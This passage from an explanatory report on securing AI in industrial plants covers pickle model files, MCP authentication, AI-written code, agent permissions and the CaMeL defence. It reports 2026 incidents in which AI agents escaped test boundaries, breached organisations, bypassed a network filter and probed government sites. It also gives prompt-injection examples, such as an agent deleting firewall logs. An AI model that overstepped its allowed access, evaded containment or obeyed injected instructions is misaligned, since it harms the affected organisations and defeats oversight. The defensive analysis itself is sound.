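| Adversarial inputs | Many small changes can add up to a different output | No, retraining helps mainly against known alterations | No known general method, though secure sensors can block one route | Yes |
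| Data poisoning | A model learns from data that an attacker has altered | Sometimes, if the maker can find the bad data and retrain | Largely, if the maker controls all the data, but not for text from the public web | Yes, for models trained on public text |
| Prompt injection | A model processes instructions and data as one text | No, but it can make attacks succeed less often | Not in current language models, and new designs remain unproven | Yes, for now |

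## Is AI being built the way software was?

AI is partly being built the way software was. AI developers have often released convenient products first and secured them later, and the AI tools that now write a lot of new code tend to leave out protections unless someone asks for them. But security fixes for AI have usually come within months or a few years, while those for older software and controllers took decades. In 2026, developers also restricted or withheld some models before their public release.

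### Model files that can run code

Developers have to save a trained model in a file before they can share it. Many use pickle, a format built into the programming language Python, because it can store almost any Python object. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which can include system commands, and the computer carries them out when someone loads the file. If an attacker replaced the file that holds the electricity company's generator model, the company would run the attacker's code just by loading the model. Microsoft's mail programs once had a similar weakness because they ran commands embedded in messages.

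*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that security researchers have publicised the danger of pickle files since 2011. In September 2022 Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing models, released a safer format called SafeTensors. It stores only the model's numbers, so a file has no instructions for an attacker to misuse. In March 2025, 44.9% of the site's popular repositories (collections of files, usually for one model) still contained pickle files.

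*PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a rise in monthly downloads of repositories containing pickle files, from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. The total may overstate the problem, because about 1.7 billion of those downloads came from repositories that also offered SafeTensors, and nobody knows which file people opened.

Newer models seem to use pickle less often. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle in 9.3% of them. Kellas and colleagues counted old repositories as well as new ones, so the two percentages don't measure a decline. They suggest that most developers now choose another format for new models, although OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM were among those still publishing pickle files.

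Compatibility has slowed the change, as it did with Siemens's controllers. The developers of PyTorch, the main toolkit for building models, added a restricted loader that allows only approved functions, and later made it the default. But Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories they checked had at least one model the loader would not open. Some software libraries turn the protection off so that their models keep working.

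Users can scan a file for dangerous instructions instead, but scanners make mistakes. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. An engineer who gets that many false alarms may start ignoring them. A utility would do better to ask its vendor for a format that cannot carry code, which removes this whole class of vulnerability, as a memory-safe language removes buffer overflows.

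### How authentication came to the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a common way to connect language models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that provides tools, such as searching a database or running a command, and runs them when an AI application sends a request. At a utility, a server might let a model look up repair records.

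Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024), part of the launch specification, described authentication as "not currently part of the core" and left developers to devise their own. Later versions added it in stages:

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No standard method of authentication |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without knowing the password |
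| June 2025 | Servers must check that an access token was meant for them |
| November 2025 | A new preferred way for applications to identify themselves |
| July 2026 | Six changes to authorization, including a check that stops an attacker from confusing one login service with another |

Even after a year of this work, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) still called authorization "OPTIONAL".

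*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links the original lack of a standard authentication method to MCP's origins as a tool for a single computer, where the AI application starts the server itself. Modbus had a similar origin, but MCP's developers added a standard method in under five months. But the gap at launch is harder to excuse for MCP, because Anthropic could learn from decades of trouble with unauthenticated services, which Modicon could not do in 1979.

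Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet, and 40.55% of them let anyone use their tools without authentication. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one that a company had meant to keep internal exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

Adding OAuth did not guarantee good security either. Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in each of the 119 servers they could test from start to finish, out of 2,428 that used OAuth. The result may not hold for the rest. Many of those sat behind strict company access controls, and their owners may have been more careful.

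*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth in July 2026, but a server without OAuth may still require a password or key. In Zhou and colleagues' larger sample, about 70% lacked OAuth, and many of those had some other protection. Padilla, an independent researcher, also found that 41.6% of the servers in one round of tests had disappeared about three days later. He takes this as a sign of hasty deployment, though it could also mean that many were experiments nobody relied on.

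MCP's maintainers have been willing to break compatibility to repair the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) warned developers of breaking changes and promised at least 12 months' notice before removing features. That willingness may fade as more people use the protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. A cloud company can update its server in an afternoon, but if a controls supplier builds an MCP server into equipment that lasts 15 years, the plant may be stuck with the original version.

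### How secure is AI-written code?

Researchers have measured very different flaw rates in AI-written code, largely because they asked different questions. In the most demanding recent test, *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 known vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and asked six AI coding agents to write the missing code. They did this at three sizes for each vulnerability, from a single function to a large part of the program, which gave each agent 450 tasks. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether a real attack on it succeeded.

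The agents' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. It was both working and secure in only 16.4% to 25.1%.

This doesn't show that AI writes worse code than people do. Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult cases, and each began with vulnerable code that had to fail the same security test, so the original human code would score zero. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model helped to write the tests and was one of the six tested, though it ranked in the middle.

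The test is close to the way many people use these tools: they ask for a feature, see that it works and move on. Software buyers in Ross Anderson's lemons market had the same difficulty judging security.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 human-written functions with versions that AI models wrote from the same short descriptions. Automated scanners found more security problems, and more severe ones, in the AI's Python and Java. In C the result was reversed, and the human code had more high-severity memory-safety problems. C matters most for plants because manufacturers write so much controller firmware in it. But the AI functions were about half as long, which may explain part of the difference. Scanner findings are also not always real vulnerabilities.

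Most of the models in that study are now old, as are the seven in *Broken by Default* (2026), which found vulnerabilities in an average of 55.8% of answers to 500 prompts. Improta and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks chosen because they tend to cause problems. The scanners reported security findings for about a third of them.

Code that people have chosen to publish looks safer. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) examined 7,703 files on the code-sharing site GitHub whose developers credited an AI tool, usually ChatGPT, and found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9% of them. Some of those files may never have handled anything an attacker could reach, and developers may have fixed others before publishing them.

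*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) suggests that people still do much of the security work. In 1,000 leading GitHub projects, developers used AI mostly for tests, documentation and routine connecting code, and wrote most of the security-critical parts themselves. The study also found nearly identical insecure passages in unrelated projects, apparently because the same models had produced them. Operators had trouble tracing ProConOS through a dozen makers' products even though it had a name and a supplier. A flaw that a model repeats in many products has neither, so no single notice would reach everyone affected.

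Memory-safe languages and parameterised queries work no matter who writes the code, but someone still has to choose them before an AI agent starts coding.

### AI agents that reached outside systems

During testing or training in 2026, several AI agents got into systems they were not meant to access. In each case, the developer had relied on a boundary that failed to contain the agent.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The test's designers assumed the agents were isolated from the outside world and from each other.

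The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic had assumed the test setup would keep the models away from real targets, but it was misconfigured.

In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the filter covered every way out. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that agents had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI could have prevented the probing by properly enforcing a short list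 of permitted addresses.

The consultant's data line at Davis-Besse was an earlier example of a weak boundary, but the agents' persistence was new. An AI agent makes a weak boundary more dangerous because it may look for one on its own.

### Did the developers' restraint come before the harm?

Some AI safety work has come before release. The large AI developers have published safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions that should follow. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI decided under its framework to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

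OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision protected the public from this model, but it followed a summer of incidents with earlier ones.

The pauses in training came after the harm. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, and announced a broader pause in September after the agent got past the filter. Anthropic halted its outside hacking tests and some of its riskier training after its own breaches. Both companies still reacted quickly compared with Microsoft, which acted in 2002 after years of attacks on its customers.

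All these measures are voluntary, and competition can weaken them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The two firms in the invented race rushed for the same reason. Anthropic's reasoning may be sound for one company, but a precaution that companies take only when they are well ahead gives little protection in a close race.

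Vulnerability reporting has also improved. Zhou and colleagues obtained nine CVE numbers for the MCP flaws they reported. Padilla registered 68 security advisories, of which 19 were public when he wrote, and kept the rest private to give developers time to fix the flaws. This happened within two years of MCP's launch, while some controller makers were still refusing CVE numbers for weaknesses in products that had been in service much longer. But the researchers found these flaws in servers that were already online, so the reports could only limit the damage.

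### Unapproved AI among infrastructure staff

Staff at infrastructure operators are using AI without waiting for their employers to choose secure tools. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed managers at 27 communications, energy and water operators between December 2025 and April 2026 for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026). Managers at all but one operator described staff using unapproved AI, and one manager estimated that 80% or 90% of people did it. The remaining operator had blocked public AI tools early on, although managers elsewhere warned that a ban mostly drives people to their own phones, where the employer can't see what they do.

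Most of this use was ordinary office work, such as drafting reports, summarising regulations and getting help with code. Staff wanted to save time, and approved tools were slow to arrive in organisations that plan their budgets four or five years ahead. Some staff uploaded engineering drawings and spreadsheets to public chatbots. An attacker who obtained such drawings could learn a lot about a plant without entering its network.

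Suppliers caused part of the problem. Several managers said that vendors had switched on unassessed AI features in software the operator already used. This is the opposite of secure by default, so even an employee who uses only approved programs can send data to an AI system that nobody has checked.

The managers reported no unapproved agents, no use in safety-critical work and no major incidents. They described some privacy breaches, which they mostly considered minor. These reports are encouraging about the present, and they fit the caution of a heavily regulated industry.

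The interviews are much weaker evidence of how well AI in a plant would withstand an attack. They concerned unapproved tools, mostly office chatbots, not predictive models connected to equipment. The 27 operators were also not a random sample, and even in a random sample of that size, finding no major incident would be consistent with a true rate of about one operator in ten.

An attack on a plant's AI could also go unnoticed, because few operators can fully see the lower levels of their networks. The managers in the Australian study could report only what they knew about. If a generator failed without warning, the electricity company would probably conclude that its model was inaccurate and retrain it. Without a protected copy of the original sensor readings, it might not be able to tell whether someone had altered the readings.

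## Which security decisions must be made early?

An operator should make a security decision early if other equipment, people or contracts will come to depend on it. For AI in a plant, these decisions include the network paths into the plant, what the model is allowed to do, the interfaces it shares with other products, the source of its training data, staff skills and long contracts. Decisions about model versions, filters and alarm thresholds can usually wait. AI tools can now find software flaws with little effort and have begun to repair them, so it is less important to get every line of code right the first time. These tools help much less when reversing a decision requires a plant outage.

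### What makes a decision hard to reverse

Suppose the electricity company lets the vendor of its generator model connect to the plant over the internet. On the first day, the company can reverse that decision by unplugging a cable. Two years later, the vendor may use the connection for updates, a contractor for remote repairs and head office for a dashboard, and the company has to find every use before closing the connection. It also can't take back data that has already left the plant, or be sure that an intruder hasn't opened another way in.

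A model's authority is easier to extend than to withdraw. A company can start with a model that only advises, then give it control of equipment once it has a good record. Withdrawing that control may only require changing one setting, but by then the company may have cut the staff who used to adjust the equipment, or be running a generator too close to its limits for people to react in time.

An interface becomes harder to change with every product that uses it. If the model sends its forecasts in a format with no way to verify the sender, and eight other systems come to read that format, switching to a safer version means changing nine products, perhaps from nine makers. This problem arose with both Modbus and Siemens's S7 protocol.

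A company has to record where its training data came from when it collects the data, because nobody can create that record later. If the company later has to discard suspect sensor readings and retrain the model, it might wait years for enough new examples of generator failures, which are rare.

Skills take a long time to build and can fade without anyone noticing. An engineer may need years to understand both the controls and the model, and operators who always rely on the model's forecasts may lose the ability to judge a generator without them.

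Security terms in a long contract need to be settled early, mostly because the operator loses bargaining power once it signs. If a 15-year service contract leaves out patches, access to logs or the right to switch the AI off, the operator may later have to buy them from a vendor with no competitor.

The decisions that are easier to change later have few such dependents. If the company keeps the previous version of its model, it can return to that version when a new one performs badly. A filter, meaning an ordinary program that checks what goes into or comes out of a model, can change without retraining. An alarm threshold is a single number, so it is also easy to change. But these decisions stay easy to change only if earlier ones allow it, since a contract can forbid the company to keep an old version. A reversible decision can also cause permanent damage, because the company might learn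 that its threshold was too high only when a generator breaks.

Suppose a secure gateway for the model's connection costs $60,000 if the company installs it along with the model. Adding it later costs $240,000, because the outage and retesting add $180,000. With these invented figures, and leaving aside any harm from attacks in the meantime, early installation is cheaper if the chance of eventually needing the gateway is above 25% (60,000 ÷ 240,000). Changing a threshold needs no outage, so the company loses little by waiting until it knows more.

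### A standard chosen for its lead times

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out part of what an AI developer would need to reach Security Level 5, protection that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state hackers. It is meant to give developers that option by 2028 or 2029 and let them activate it within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore covers only measures that take years of planning and "cannot be retrofitted on short notice".

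The most sensitive rooms need shielding that stops radio signals from leaking out. This is best built into the walls, so it should be planned before construction. Chips take even longer. Thiergart and colleagues find that current AI processors lack some of the protections they want, such as defences against physical tampering. Chip makers need years to add such features, so developers have to ask for them while the chip is still being designed. The draft also asks developers to set up five levels of staff vetting, and it leaves many other controls to later versions.

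The draft is written for AI developers protecting their most advanced models, not for utilities. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion, so most of its requirements are of no use to a small water company. It is also only version 0.1. Security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but that doesn't commit either company to following it. A utility could still use the draft's method by asking which protections would take longer to add than the warning time it is likely to have.

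### The case that AI makes later repair cheap

This assumes that later repairs will stay expensive. Studies of ordinary software projects have already cast doubt on the claim that late fixes always cost far more than early ones, and AI may make late fixes much cheaper still.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the idea in a two-year competition. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' automated systems searched 54 million lines of code, based on real software, for flaws the organisers had planted. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

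These are combined totals, so a customer who used only one of the systems should expect less. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had inserted. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the six in C. Six is a small sample, and the systems did about equally well in both languages on the inserted flaws. But the C result matters more to plants because much of their firmware is in C.

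Newer models have found far more flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. After a month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Many of the flaws the model found were ten or twenty years old, and Anthropic described a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In October, an unreleased OpenAI model produced 948 working attacks on a standard version of Linux for about $1,300 each, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Each attack would let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it.

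Jen Easterly, who led CISA when it began its secure-by-design campaign, argues in Foreign Affairs' *The End of Cybersecurity* that rewriting the decades-old code beneath critical infrastructure used to cost too much to make business sense, and that AI could change this. SC Media's *Expert says AI could make cybersecurity teams obsolete* quotes her as saying "I believe it will lead to the end of cybersecurity". She means that breaches could become uncommon once AI has repaired enough flawed code, provided people build and govern the AI itself securely. Her argument partly supports secure by design, because she blames poor software for most of the trouble, but it also suggests that makers will be able to fix old mistakes cheaply.

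Some software makers already fix flaws much faster. Hackaday reports that Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month the year before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

Open-source software, which is free for anyone to reuse and often depends on volunteers, has done much worse. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives Anthropic's counts for May. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) give later ones:

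| Date | Findings | Marked as fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 23,019 | 97 | 0.4% |
| September 2026 | 26,153 | 202 | 0.8% |
| November 2026 | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

The table makes repair look slower than it is. Anthropic reports most flaws only after people have checked them, so maintainers have never heard of most of the findings. The records are also inconsistent. In September, one Anthropic page listed 421 fixes and another listed 202. VulnCheck, Garrity's employer, also sells competing information about vulnerabilities. Even so, findings grew by nearly 12,000 between September and November, while fixes grew by 15. Anthropic says the limit is now people's capacity to check, report and patch flaws, and that some maintainers have asked it to slow down. Not every finding needs a patch. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of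 34 published reports.

AI has therefore made repair much cheaper for companies that own their code and can pay people to review the changes. Controller makers could be among them, though neither DARPA's competition nor Anthropic's figures show this directly.

### Does cheap repair reach a plant?

Even in ordinary IT, a completed fix takes time to reach users. In October, Linux developers changed four lines of code to fix a serious flaw that Anthropic had reported. Hackaday found that about two weeks later, Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major suppliers of Linux, still listed their versions as vulnerable.

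Plants usually take longer. In a study by the security company Kaspersky, 31.4% of industrial organisations patched OT monthly, 46.9% every few months and 12.4% once or twice a year. In a survey reported by SecurityWeek, nearly 60% of respondents waited for planned downtime. Respondents named a lack of staff or expertise (48%), the risk of disruption (47%) and a lack of vendor support or testing (43%) as obstacles to regular patching. AI might help with testing, but it can't remove the inconvenience of an outage.

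Health care may be even slower. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, an official from a US health research agency said the sector takes an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days elsewhere. The agency helped run DARPA's competition, so it had some reason to stress the problem. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022) examined 132 delayed patching tasks at two health care organisations and found that human and organisational factors caused delays as well as technology.

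Faster patching by vendors may achieve little alone, because plants must still wait for an outage to install the patches. SecurityWeek's *Average Patching Time for SCADA Flaws Is 150 Days* reported in 2017 that vendors took that long to patch software for supervising plants. If AI cuts the 150 days to one, and a plant installs patches during one outage a year, a patch that arrives at a random time waits about 182 days on average. The plant's total exposure then falls from about 332 days to 183, which is still more than half as long as before.

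The remaining wait to install a patch may also become more dangerous, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw is. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one group whose AI turns a new patch into a working attack without human help. It also reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, now lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished testing them. An office might accept the risk of installing these patches early, but an operator whose equipment can injure people would find it much harder to justify.

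If AI made the programming in the gateway example free, the gateway would cost $20,000 early and $200,000 late. Installing it early would then pay whenever the chance of needing it was above 10%, down from 25%. Cheaper programming strengthens the case for early work here because the outage would still cost as much.

Being able to patch controllers without stopping them would change this calculation. *ICSPatch* (2022) describes a method that usually located a flaw in a control program in under a minute, then repaired the program in memory while the controller ran. It was tested on small controllers in a test setting. If it worked in real plants, more of the decisions that are hard today would become easy, though operators would still have to trust the change to a live process.

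Equipment that its maker no longer supports is a harder case. AI might write a patch for an abandoned controller, but someone would have to work out how the firmware behaves, test the patch and take responsibility if it failed. The firewalls that protect old controllers also go out of date. In November, SonicWall told customers to replace one generation of its firewalls immediately.

Some flaws cannot be patched. In 2021 Claroty, an OT security company, disclosed a flaw in Rockwell Automation's Logix controllers that let an attacker connect remotely and install malicious code or firmware. Rockwell decided that a patch could not fix it and advised owners to take precautions such as limiting the controllers' exposure to the internet. CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (April 2026) reported that attackers had disrupted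 internet-facing Rockwell controllers in several sectors. Claroty says they exploited the flaw it disclosed in 2021. In July, CISA added that attackers had also targeted equipment from Schneider Electric and Siemens. An early decision to keep the Logix controllers off the internet would have helped their owners where a 45-minute patch could not.

Plants don't need to fix every vulnerability right away. In *Launched*, its summary of 2025 findings, the OT security company Dragos reports that only 3% of the vulnerabilities it assessed needed immediate action. Another 71% could wait for the next maintenance period or for other protections, such as tighter network access. These figures predate Mythos Preview, and faster attackers may raise the 3%. They also depend on the operator being able to tighten network access, and building a network that allows this is one of the decisions to make early.

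### The risk of fixing rules too early

Regulators and standards bodies can also make security decisions too early. A rule that names today's best defence may force companies to keep using it after researchers have found a better one or shown that it doesn't work. For example, Help Net Security reports an experiment by three universities in which AI agents retrained on a larger set of prompt injection attacks became easier to hijack in three of four tests. A rule requiring makers to train agents on as many of these attacks as possible would seem reasonable, but it could make some agents less secure.

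Voluntary security advice can become a requirement in practice. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) warns that NIST's security publications have often become part of what regulators expect, and that the same could happen with its new draft on AI data centres while AI policy is still changing quickly. National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release "Careful Adoption" Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) expects much the same of the allied governments' advice on AI agents, which could shape what courts count as reasonable care. Easterly, who supports regulation, complained in FIA's *AI and quantum are reshaping cyber risk* that badly made rules had pushed companies into "box-checking exercises". In a plant, the effects of a bad rule can last as long as the equipment built to meet it.

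Waiting can also cause harm, as Modbus shows. A sensible compromise is to decide early on the results that would be hard to change later and leave the methods open. For example, requiring that an operator be able to disconnect a model and keep the generator running would make sense for almost any model, but a requirement to use a particular filter could be out of date within a year. Rules about results are harder to audit, though, and auditors have already missed serious weaknesses in controllers.

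The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* suggests another way to keep rules adjustable, by adding AI requirements to a proven general standard until a dedicated one exists. Thiergart and colleagues do this with NIST's general catalogue of security controls, so if their AI-specific additions prove wrong, they can revise those without reopening the rest. They say that new evidence may change their requirements, and they list what they don't know, including whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data.

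## What does a secure design for AI in a plant look like?

A secure design for AI in a plant assumes that the model will sometimes be wrong, fooled or unavailable, and keeps the plant safe when that happens. Most of the protection therefore lies outside the model, in one-way connections, narrow permissions, ordinary control equipment and people who can check its answers independently. Engineers already know how to build nearly all of this for a predictive model that only gives advice. AI agents that use language models are harder to protect, because one of the strongest known defences also makes them less useful.

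### Building the generator system

In their December 2025 principles, CISA and its partners tell operators to ask first whether they need AI. An established method may do the job with less hardware, software and upkeep. The electricity company might find, for example, that a fixed limit on vibration already warns of most failures a week ahead. It would then have to decide whether the model's three extra weeks of warning are worth the cost.

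If the company goes ahead, the model will need readings from the plant but not access to its network. The agencies therefore prefer that a computer inside the plant push the data out, so that nothing outside has a standing connection into the OT network. For data bound for the business network, they recommend one-way transfer and a staging area that staff can audit. Some one-way links enforce the direction physically, with a light source at the plant's end of a cable and only a detector at the other. The Slammer worm could not have entered Davis-Besse through such a link.

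One-way links are also less convenient. The agencies would prefer operators to follow the model's performance on the screens they already use, but those screens are inside the plant, so the information would need a path back in. A separate screen in the maintenance office is safer, though staff may look at it less often.

Under the principle of least privilege, the company should give the model read-only access to the stored readings. The model also needs its own account, separate from the maintenance team's, so that an investigator can tell from the logs whether a person or the model made a request. If the company recorded every input and output with its time, it could later compare a bad forecast with the readings behind it. In the agencies' example, the company also keeps data collection below 80% of the network's capacity, presumably to leave room for the messages that run the plant.

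Testing begins on simulated controllers, away from the live plant. These tests are quick and suit questions that don't involve physical effects. Later tests use real control hardware on a system that isn't running the plant. Only then should the company try the model on the working plant, where it could run alongside the old maintenance schedule for some months before anyone relies on it. The agencies also warn against exposing production data in test systems. But a model that predicts failures is hard to test without real failure records, so the company may have to protect its test system almost as well as the plant.

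Before the model goes live, the company should decide when it would stop using the model. CISA advises operators to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI. The company might go back to its old inspection schedule if the model missed two failures in a quarter, or if its forecasts became erratic. Ordinary statistics can detect erratic forecasts. If the model rarely predicts less than 30 or more than 50 hours of downtime a month, someone should investigate a forecast of 80. The cause could be a real fault, tampering, or a change in how the plant runs that makes the training data out of date.

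A company can go back to its old schedule only if it has kept that schedule and still has people with the skills to carry it out. CISA suggests training staff to check the model's output against other sensors or their own senses. It also wants operators to update their existing safety procedures and incident plans to cover the new ways that AI can fail and how to bypass it.

The agencies are much firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, partly because they can invent convincing but false information. The rule is easy to apply to a model that would open a valve, but harder to apply to a chatbot whose answers a technician may follow.

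### How many of the alarms would be real?

The agencies also advise operators to compare a model's false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose the company has 200 generators, and 1% of them are about to fail in any given month. The model detects 90% of those, and it wrongly raises an alarm for 5% of the healthy ones. These are the results in an average month:

| | About to fail | Healthy | Total |
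|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1.8 | 9.9 | 11.7 |
| No alarm | 0.2 | 188.1 | 188.3 |
| Total | 2 | 198 | 200 |

Only about 15% of the alarms are real (1.8 out of 11.7). The model correctly classifies 95% of the healthy generators, but they outnumber the failing ones by 99 to 1, so even a 5% error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% (1.8 of the 198 healthy generators).

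The company could make the model less sensitive, but the model would then usually miss more failures. If the detection rate fell to 60% and the false alarm rate to 0.9%, about 40% of the alarms would be real, but the model would miss nearly ten failures a year, up from two or three.

The company could also send a technician with a handheld vibration meter to every generator that raises an alarm. If this check also detects 90% of real faults and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, about 77% of the confirmed alarms will be real. That assumes errors in the two checks are independent, but a harmless vibration could cause both to report a fault. The visits also wouldn't reveal an attack that made a failing generator look healthy, because that generator wouldn't raise an alarm. Visiting a few other generators at random would give the company some chance of noticing such an attack.

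Whether 15% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If a technician's visit costs $500 and a failure costs $100,000, the company would spend about $5,850 a month on visits and catch failures that would otherwise cost $180,000. The false alarms would be well worth it, as long as technicians kept taking alarms seriously. If each alarm automatically shut down a generator, the same model would stop about ten healthy ones a month.

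### A simple controller that can overrule the model

Suppose the company later installs a learned controller that adjusts a generator's load to save fuel. Engineers can't test it in every situation that will arise. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, lets a plant use such a controller without fully trusting it. A much simpler safety controller stands by, and a small monitoring program switches between the two. Engineers then need to verify only the safety controller and the monitor.

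The monitor has to act while the safety controller can still prevent damage. Suppose the generator's bearings must not go above 100°C and can heat up by at most 2°C a minute. The monitor checks once a minute, and the safety controller needs four minutes to stop a rise. In the worst case, the bearings heat up for one minute before the next check and four minutes after the switch, which adds 10°C, so the monitor must switch to the safety controller at 90°C.

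Simplex is useful for AI because the monitor works regardless of why the learned controller went wrong. It responds to a high temperature in the same way whether the cause is poisoned data, an altered input or a poor design. CISA wants every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and Simplex is one way to do that before damage occurs.

The design works only if the engineers know the limits and the safety controller is independent. If both controllers use the same temperature sensor, an attacker can defeat both by altering its readings, so the safety controller needs its own sensor and connection. The plant also needs a safe state to return to. Reducing the load is safe for a single generator, but if 50 generators with the same learned controller all reduce their load at once, the grid could run short of power.

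The forecasting model doesn't control anything, so it needs no monitor of this kind. But the company should leave each generator's ordinary overheating protection connected and never let the model change that protection's settings.

### What should agents be allowed to do?

Utilities mostly use language models for office work, but an agent that files work orders can still affect the plant. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. It advises organisations never to give an agent broad access, especially to critical systems. It also points out that dropping a low-value process may be safer than handing it to an agent.

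One of its examples is an agent that installs patches and has permission to change files almost anywhere on a company's computers. Someone outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs, although the person who asked has no right to delete them. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, because the company has given the agent far more access than its job requires.

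Under the agencies' advice, the agent that files work orders would have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, and it could not extend those permissions or edit the logs of its own actions. The company could use one agent to read contractors' reports and another to file the orders, with strict limits on what passes between them. The company would begin with a small trial and expand the agent's powers only after checking the results.

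People would have to approve any action with serious consequences, and the designers or operators would decide in advance which actions those are. If the agent decided which actions needed approval, a hidden instruction in a report could lead it to treat a serious action as too minor.

The agencies also want an agent to stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. This suits a work order, which can wait. An agent that stopped while controlling a pump could cause an accident, so conventional equipment would have to take over. The guidance mainly concerns office IT and refers readers to the December principles for OT.

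The agencies' guidance contains dozens of recommendations, more than a small water company could carry out, and the agencies admit that it is nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably with present methods. Until those methods improve, they tell organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. For a small operator, the cheapest way to follow that advice is probably to refuse an agent access to the plant.

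### Keeping a document from choosing an agent's actions

Even an agent with few permissions may have to read documents from outsiders, and prompt injection in those documents can cause it to use those permissions to harm the company. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, lets an agent use a document without letting the document's text determine the agent's actions. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with an e-mail assistant, but it would work much the same way for contractors' reports.

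Suppose an employee asks the agent to read the latest report and open a work order for the pump it mentions:

1. A "privileged" model receives only the employee's request and writes a short program. The program fetches the report, extracts the pump's number and opens a work order for that pump.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the report and returns the number. It has no tools, so it can't take any action.
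3. An ordinary program runs the steps and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it checks the company's rules about which data the action may use.

If the report contains a hidden instruction to record a skipped inspection as complete, nothing happens, because the plan has no such step. Like a parameterised query, CaMeL fixes the structure of the task before untrusted text arrives.

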